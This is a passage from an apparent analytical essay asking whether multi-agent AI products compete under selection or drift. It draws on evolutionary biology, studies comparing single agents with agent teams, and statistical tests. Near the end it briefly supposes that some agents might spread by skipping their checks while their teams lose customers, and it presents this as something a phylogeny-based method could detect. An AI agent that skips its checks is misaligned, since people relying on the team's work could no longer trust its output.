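| Number of groups | About 4 in many genera, 100 to 1,000 in larger clades | Clans of several peoples, on an island with over 1,000 languages | About 5,400 a year |
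| Time span | Millions of years | Generations of 25 years | About four decades |
| Evidence of selection | Consistent for some traits, close to zero on average for others | Up to 31.3% of clans lost per generation, for unknown reasons | Lasting profits beyond chance, but no lasting growth beyond chance |
| Verdict | Selection in large clades, often chance in small ones | Fast enough to spread customs over centuries, if customs affect survival | Real differences, but weak signs that better firms take over |

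Companies resemble AI collectives more than species or human groups do. People design both, rivals can copy both, and owners can merge them or shut them down for reasons unrelated to how they work. But economists can compare thousands of companies in dozens of industries, whose luck is partly independent, while the AI market has six products from five owners. A company's fate can also differ from that of the agent team it sells. Anthropic could prosper for decades on single agents while its agent teams remained an experiment that few customers switch on.

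The clans are a better match for takeovers. SpaceX absorbed Cursor much as a victorious clan absorbs the people of a defeated one, but Cursor's harness replaced SpaceX's own, which is the reverse of the organisational outcome Zhang and Mace describe.

AI products also disappear faster. One in seven disappeared in ten months, nearly as large a share as the median New Guinean people lost in 25 years. At that rate, a trait could spread from one of seven products to six in about 19 years if every product that disappeared lacked it. Rivals can copy a visible feature in far less time.

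Species are the worst match for AI collectives in most respects, because a species can't deliberately copy another's traits. But they are the only one of the three that researchers regularly study in populations as small as the AI market. Palaeontologists get around the small numbers by looking for the same trait in many separate clades, as they did with geographic range. There is only one market for AI collectives, so it is more like a single genus, and it has had seven or fewer collectives for most of its history.

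## Whether success follows organisation, and how to tell selection from luck

Researchers can test how much organisation matters by giving the same jobs to differently organised teams that run on the same model, though they can't rerun the history of the market for AI collectives. If organisation hardly changes how well a team works, customers have little reason to prefer one design over another, and a product's success must have other causes.

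### Same model, different teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest such comparison, tested up to nine language models on six kinds of task. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work apart and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the members debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other members can also talk among themselves. The single agents and the teams all had the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

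The table shows how much better or worse the teams did than a single agent. The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
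| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent makes an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages between them used computing that the agents needed for the task.

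Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. A customer using a centralised team would gain 28 percentage points on financial tasks and lose 29 on Minecraft tasks. So whether customers favour lead agents depends on their work, and a change in the mix of customers could reverse the direction of selection.

Collectives also compete with one another, not just with single agents. In financial analysis, the three kinds of team whose agents communicate all scored between 60.4% and 63.1%. If customers chose products in proportion to these scores, the best kind would have less than a 5% advantage over the worst. With five products, multiplying the number of products by this advantage gives about 0.2, which is far too low for selection to outweigh drift. Teams whose agents work independently did much worse on some tasks, so selection could remove them more easily.

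### How much depends on the details

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) tested teams running on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, on 117 Minecraft problems of the same kind. The paper also includes one of the products on the market, OpenAI's Codex.

| Team | Problems solved out of 117 |
|---|---|
| Decentralised | 46 |
| Centralised | 57 |
| Hybrid | 61 |
| Codex with its built-in subagents | 69 |
| Codex as a single agent | 71 |
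| AutoSwarm without review by a supervisor | 72 |
| Independent | 82 |
| AutoSwarm | 87 |

Independent teams performed worst in the earlier study, but here they beat the single agent and the other three basic designs. The two studies used different models and defined "independent" differently. In the earlier study, a program joined the agents' answers, whereas here the agents worked in a shared environment and nothing combined their work afterwards. A label such as "independent" or "centralised" may therefore be too broad to count as one collective trait.

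AutoSwarm defines in advance what each agent must deliver, and a supervising agent reviews the result before other agents can build on it. Without that review, AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer problems. This is the most direct evidence here that checking can help, although each version ran only once and the researchers were testing a system they had designed.

The result also limits Kim and colleagues' rule that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The rule was right in 94% of cases on two of their benchmarks, but Codex alone solved 61% of the Minecraft problems and AutoSwarm still improved on it. The journal version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

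Other comparisons also show that results depend on the task. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on 3,302 problems, in three runs, all using GPT-4.1. One design, EvoAgent, solved 79.7% of the problems, against 76.7% for the single agent. The other five did worse. On a separate set of research tasks, EvoAgent fell slightly behind the single agent, and the best result came from Jarvis, a design that had scored only 69.3% on the main set.

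Discussion among agents can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school mathematics problems on which one agent in a team called ChatEval gave a clear first answer. After discussion, the team had corrected six wrong answers and replaced 36 right ones with wrong ones.

### Organisation or extra computing

Teams usually do more computing than single agents, and that alone can improve their results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. On questions that require several connected facts, the single agent was the best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

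They explain this with a result from information theory. Suppose C is everything a single agent knows about a question, and M is the message that one agent writes from C for another to use. If Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything in front of it. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and then a team that divides the material well may do better.

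Researchers disagree on whether a fair comparison requires equal computing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes fixing the model, tools, basic instructions and available information, but letting each team use as much computing as its structure requires. This comparison is closer to what a customer buys, since a product's price reflects its computing. Equal budgets are better for finding out whether customers would be selecting a team's organisation or only its extra computing. If a team wins only because it thinks for longer, a rival can match it by letting a single agent think for longer, without copying the team's organisation.

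Anthropic, which sells teams of agents, admits that customers often use several agents where one would do better. Its *Building multi-agent systems* mentions companies that adopted elaborate teams before they knew whether the design helped, spent months on them, and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

### Differences that come from nothing

Some differences between teams are noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, tested two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts, and compared both with no sharing. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and handled 100 customer-service tasks for a shop. In the first round there were no failures to share yet, so all three versions should have done equally well.

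One of the versions nevertheless beat another by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the same version was three points behind. They estimated a range for the difference between two versions with equivalent set-ups, and its upper end was 12 points. Seven of the ten gains they collected from other papers on teams of agents were smaller than that. Some of those gains may still be real, because noise varies with the task and model. The noise was close to zero when the same model handled 30 airline tasks.

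Detecting a small advantage therefore takes a large experiment. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a five-point improvement over a 50% success rate takes about 1,000 tasks, even if both teams attempt the same ones. A ten-point improvement takes about 250. Codex solved two fewer problems with subagents than without them, a difference much too small to show that subagents do harm. AutoSwarm solved 16 more problems than Codex, which is a large enough lead to take seriously, though it comes from only one run.

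Customers face the same problem with less data. Someone who tries two products on ten jobs each and keeps whichever did better will often keep the worse product by chance, even if organisation makes a real difference. Heritable differences between products then explain less of their success, so selection is weaker.

### Hitchhiking and genetic draft

A design can also spread because of the product it belongs to. Li and colleagues compared systems on 80 investment-banking tasks by the share of the requirements each one met. GPT-5.6-Luna met 40.9% on its own, and AutoSwarm, a team running on the same model, met 47.0%. A newer model, GPT-6-Luna, met 45.5% on its own. Changing the model therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that the team gave. A product with a mediocre team and a new model could easily beat one with a good team and an old model, and if it took over the market,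 its mediocre organisation would spread too.

The geneticist John Gillespie described a similar process, which he called genetic draft. Suppose two versions of a gene are equally useful, and a beneficial mutation appears close to one of them on the same chromosome. As the mutation spreads, that version spreads with it, and the other may disappear. Chance determines when the mutation appears and which version it appears beside.

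Draft removes variation, as drift does, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gillespie holds that draft depends less on population size. Suppose four of five products have lead agents and the fifth has agents that debate as equals. The two designs are equally good, and each product has the same chance of getting a breakthrough model that wins the whole market. The chance that only lead agents will be left is 80%. With 500 products, 400 of which have lead agents, the chance is still 80%, and one breakthrough is still enough. Drift alone would take hundreds of collective generations to eliminate one of the designs. Having more competitors would therefore protect a market's variety from drift, but not from draft.

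Separating organisation from the model would help. If customers can run any harness on the winning model, a rival's team design can survive even if its model loses. IDC expects closer ties between models and harnesses after OpenAI's break with Cursor, and those ties would make such survival less likely.

Distribution can spread a design in the same way. OpenAI turns subagents on by default, so they reach Codex users who never chose them. A count of customers would make the design look very successful, whether or not it does better work than a single agent.

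Hitchhiking can happen without a complete takeover. Among m products, two unrelated traits have a typical chance correlation of 1/√(m − 1), positive or negative. That is 0.1 among 100 products but 0.5 among five. If customers select strongly for good models, with a selection differential of 1, then with five products a team design that makes no difference will typically get a selection differential of 0.5 for or against it. Observers would see customers consistently moving towards one design, although none of them cared about it.

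### How far success depends on the product itself

Boudry and Friederich borrow a measure from Godfrey-Smith that helps tell selection from luck. It is how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic features, which are those it has regardless of its surroundings. A large wing is intrinsic to a bird, but being where lightning strikes is not.

One can judge why a product succeeds by imagining that an unknown company launches a copy with the same model, instructions and division of work, but without the original's owner, reputation or customers. If the copy would do almost as well, the original's success depends mostly on its intrinsic features, but if the copy would fail, much of that success comes from the original's surroundings. Cursor depends on its surroundings, since it could lose OpenAI's models because of its new owner.

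A high value would not show that organisation matters, because a product can win because of its model, which is an intrinsic feature, while its team design spreads with it without contributing to the success. A test of whether checking matters would need a copy that differs from the original only in checking.

Godfrey-Smith also considers how smoothly success varies with design. Selection can improve a successful design gradually if small changes to it usually have small effects. AutoSwarm solved 15 fewer problems without one of its components, so a seemingly minor change could make its successors do much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Godfrey-Smith still relies on random sampling to explain why drift matters more in small populations. His measure helps to describe a market in which luck decides which collectives succeed, but it doesn't replace the mathematics of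 drift.

### Whether a fitter product's failure is drift

Suppose a product that checks its code has a 60% chance of beating an otherwise identical rival that doesn't, but it loses. Philosophers disagree about whether the loss is drift.

In 1984 John Beatty described selection as discriminate sampling and drift as indiscriminate sampling, in which physical differences between organisms don't affect which of them become parents. He noticed that when the fitter organisms do worse, an unlikely result of selection looks just like drift. Roberta Millstein replied in 2002 that this difficulty disappears if "selection" and "drift" refer to processes rather than results. If heritable differences helped cause the difference in success, the process was selection, however surprising the result.

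Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew took the opposite view in the same year. For them, drift is a departure from what the fitnesses predict, whatever caused it. The two definitions give different verdicts on the same events:

| What happens to the product that checks | Millstein | Walsh, Lewens and Ariew |
|---|---|---|
| It loses because its code happens to break while customers are trying it out | Selection, with an unlikely result | Drift: 0.6 wins fewer than expected |
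| It loses because its owner goes bankrupt over a property deal | Drift | Drift: 0.6 wins fewer than expected |
| It wins because its code breaks less often | Selection | Drift: 0.4 wins more than expected |
| It wins because its rival's owner goes bankrupt | Drift | Drift: 0.4 wins more than expected |

The right-hand column always contains some drift, meaning departure from the expected result, because a single contest can't produce 0.6 wins. Only repeated contests can show whether the better product wins 60% of the time.

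The definitions also require different evidence. To use Millstein's definition, we need to know why a particular product won, and customers' reasons and company records might reveal that even for a single event. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew's definition depends on how often the product would have won if the competition were repeated, which we can't learn from one history. Millstein's question is therefore usually easier to investigate in a market with few products.

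But many sales don't fit either of her categories. A customer may choose a product partly because its code works and partly because a friend recommended it. Robert Brandon argues that selection and drift are a single process of sampling, which is seldom completely indiscriminate. On his view, selection is the part of the result that matches expected differences in success, and drift is any deviation from what those differences predict.

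In 2013, Hayley Clatterbuck, Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin rejected the idea that selection can outweigh drift or the reverse. The effective number of groups and the selective advantage together determine how likely each outcome is. Asking which of them was responsible for an outcome, they argued, is like asking whether four heads in ten tosses came from the coin's fairness or from the number of tosses. Robert Brandon and Lenore Fleming replied that the three treat drift sometimes as a cause and sometimes as a result, and that biologists have other ways to compare the strength of selection and drift. The dispute doesn't change any of the probabilities. A design with a 10% advantage that starts in one of five products still takes over 24% of the time.

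### What five products can show

Suppose someone ranks five products by how much of their work a second agent checks, then by how many customers they have, and the two rankings match perfectly. Five products can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so if checking had nothing to do with success, the chance of a perfect match would be 1/120, or 0.8%.

Often a trait is either present or absent. Suppose two of the five products have a lead agent, and they finish first and second. There are ten ways to pick two products out of five, so the chance of this happening by luck is 1/10. This is the strongest possible result for the trait, but it still misses the usual threshold of 1/20. With six products, three of which have the trait, the chance that those three take the top three places by luck is exactly 1/20.

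Even a large effect would usually fail to produce the perfect result. Suppose a lead agent doubles a product's expected success, and each place goes to one of the remaining products with probability proportional to its expected success. A product with a lead agent comes first with probability 4/7, and the other then comes second with probability 2/5. The perfect result therefore has a 23% chance, compared with 10% if lead agents make no difference. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing the result should now give the doubling a probability of about 70%.

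These calculations hold only if the observer chose the trait in advance. With ten unrelated traits, each present in two of the five products, there is a 65% chance that the top two products share at least one of them by luck. An analyst who starts with the winners and then looks for what they have in common will nearly always find something.

Shared ancestry makes these results more likely to arise by luck. If the two products with lead agents are near-copies that always finish next to each other, they count as one case competing with three others, and the chance of their coming top by luck rises from 1/10 to 1/4. The perfect ranking can lose even more of its value as evidence. If the five products are two pairs of near-copies and one separate product, there are only three independent cases, and the chance of a match by luck rises from 1/120 to 1/6. A shared supplier has a similar effect,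 as the earlier formula for counting independent cases shows.

### Tests for trends

The share of products that check their work can rise for several years by chance, even if the market does not favour checking. We can compare the rise with a random walk, as we did for firms' profits. Suppose the average share of checked work changes by about six percentage points a year, with rises and falls equally likely. Over four years, random changes will typically move it by 6 × √4 = 12 points. A rise of 12 points would therefore be unremarkable, but one of more than 24 would be hard to explain by chance.

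This test needs regular measurements of the same trait over many years or versions. Moonshot AI has raised its maximum team size once, from 100 agents to 300, and one change can't show a trend. To separate selection from changes that engineers make to every product, researchers would also need to know which products gained customers and how each had changed.

Differences between populations are another possible sign of drift. In the 1950s Maxime Lamotte studied more than 900 populations of a land snail whose shells vary in colour and banding. Small populations differed from one another more than large ones, as expected if drift matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lamotte argued that drift and selection for camouflage both played a substantial role.

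A similar study of AI collectives would compare dozens of separate markets, such as legal research, accounting and customer service. If typical team design varied more among markets with three competitors than among markets with 30, that would suggest drift. The researchers would have to check that small markets don't just have more unusual needs. They would also need the number of competitors at each date. When Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that changes in a population of moths were too large for drift, Sewall Wright pointed out that they had no population counts for the years with the largest changes, when the population might have been very small.

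### Looking for selection in family trees

Family trees can reveal a conflict between what helps members and what helps groups. Bonetti Franceschi and Volz developed a method for this in 2024 using the virus that causes Covid-19. A mutation that helps the virus multiply inside a patient should appear unusually often. But if it also makes the virus spread less easily between patients, the viruses carrying it should form small, short-lived branches.

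Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, tested a modified version on simulated epidemics, where they knew which mutations caused such a conflict. For each mutation, the method:

1. counts how often it arose independently, and compares the count with that of other mutations
2. ranks the size and duration of each resulting branch among branches that began with other mutations, in the same period or the same part of the tree
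3. checks whether the average rank is lower than chance would produce.

The method detected mutations that changed fitness by 30%, but not ones that changed it by 10%. Most simulations had 200,000 people, and some had 1.2 million. Changes in public health policy and the arrival of new strains had little effect on the method's performance.

In AI collectives, researchers could use the method to look for agents that spread by skipping their checks while their teams lose customers. They would need the complete ancestry of many thousands of team configurations, with a record of when each change first appeared. Moreno and colleagues warn that their statistical test is unreliable with only about 30 observations, so six products are far too few. There could be enough shared configurations, but they lack the public record of descent that open models have.

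The method also tests only for conflict between levels, so it would not detect the effect of checking if checking helped both the agents that do it and their teams.

### Repeated inventions

If a design succeeds in several places that invented it independently, luck becomes a less convincing explanation. Suppose five companies each add a checking agent without knowing about the others, and each then grows faster than its most similar competitor without one. If checking made no difference, all five would grow faster only once in 32 times (1/2⁵). Comparing similar companies also makes it less likely that the difference comes from the model or the size of the owner.

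It is hard to show that the inventions were independent. Researchers would need dated records of each design and evidence of where the engineers got the idea. If all five companies asked the same language model how to organise their teams, its advice would be the common source. The sample also has to include failures, because a list of successful products that check their work leaves out the companies that tried checking and then closed.

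### Markets that researchers can rerun

Researchers can repeat a simulated market many times, which they can't do with history. They could rebuild the market of 20 single agents that ran on Claude, using teams instead. Four teams would get the same model, tools and starting money, but only two would check their work. When a team goes bankrupt, a copy of a surviving team replaces it. After many replacements, either all four teams check their work or none does.

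If checking makes no difference, it will win in about half of the markets. The chance of it winning 15 or more of 20 markets by luck alone is only about 2%. A practice that doubles expected success would win 80% of markets, so researchers could expect to detect it with roughly 20. A practice with a 10% advantage would win only 55%, so detecting it would take nearly 900. Control markets in which teams leave at random would show how much of the result comes from the way the program replaces teams.

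As in the market of single agents, however, what the simulated customers pay for could determine the winner.

A company could run a more realistic experiment by randomly assigning its customers to different teams within one product. The model, price and brand would be the same for everyone, so none of them could explain why one design spread more than another. The company would have to record how many customers in each group stayed and how many reused their team's design when creating a new team. If it compared only success rates on separate sets of jobs, it would need nearly 1,600 jobs in each group to detect an improvement from 50% to 55%, by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's calculation. A company with a popular product could collect that many quickly, but a market of six products has too few independent companies for the same comparison.
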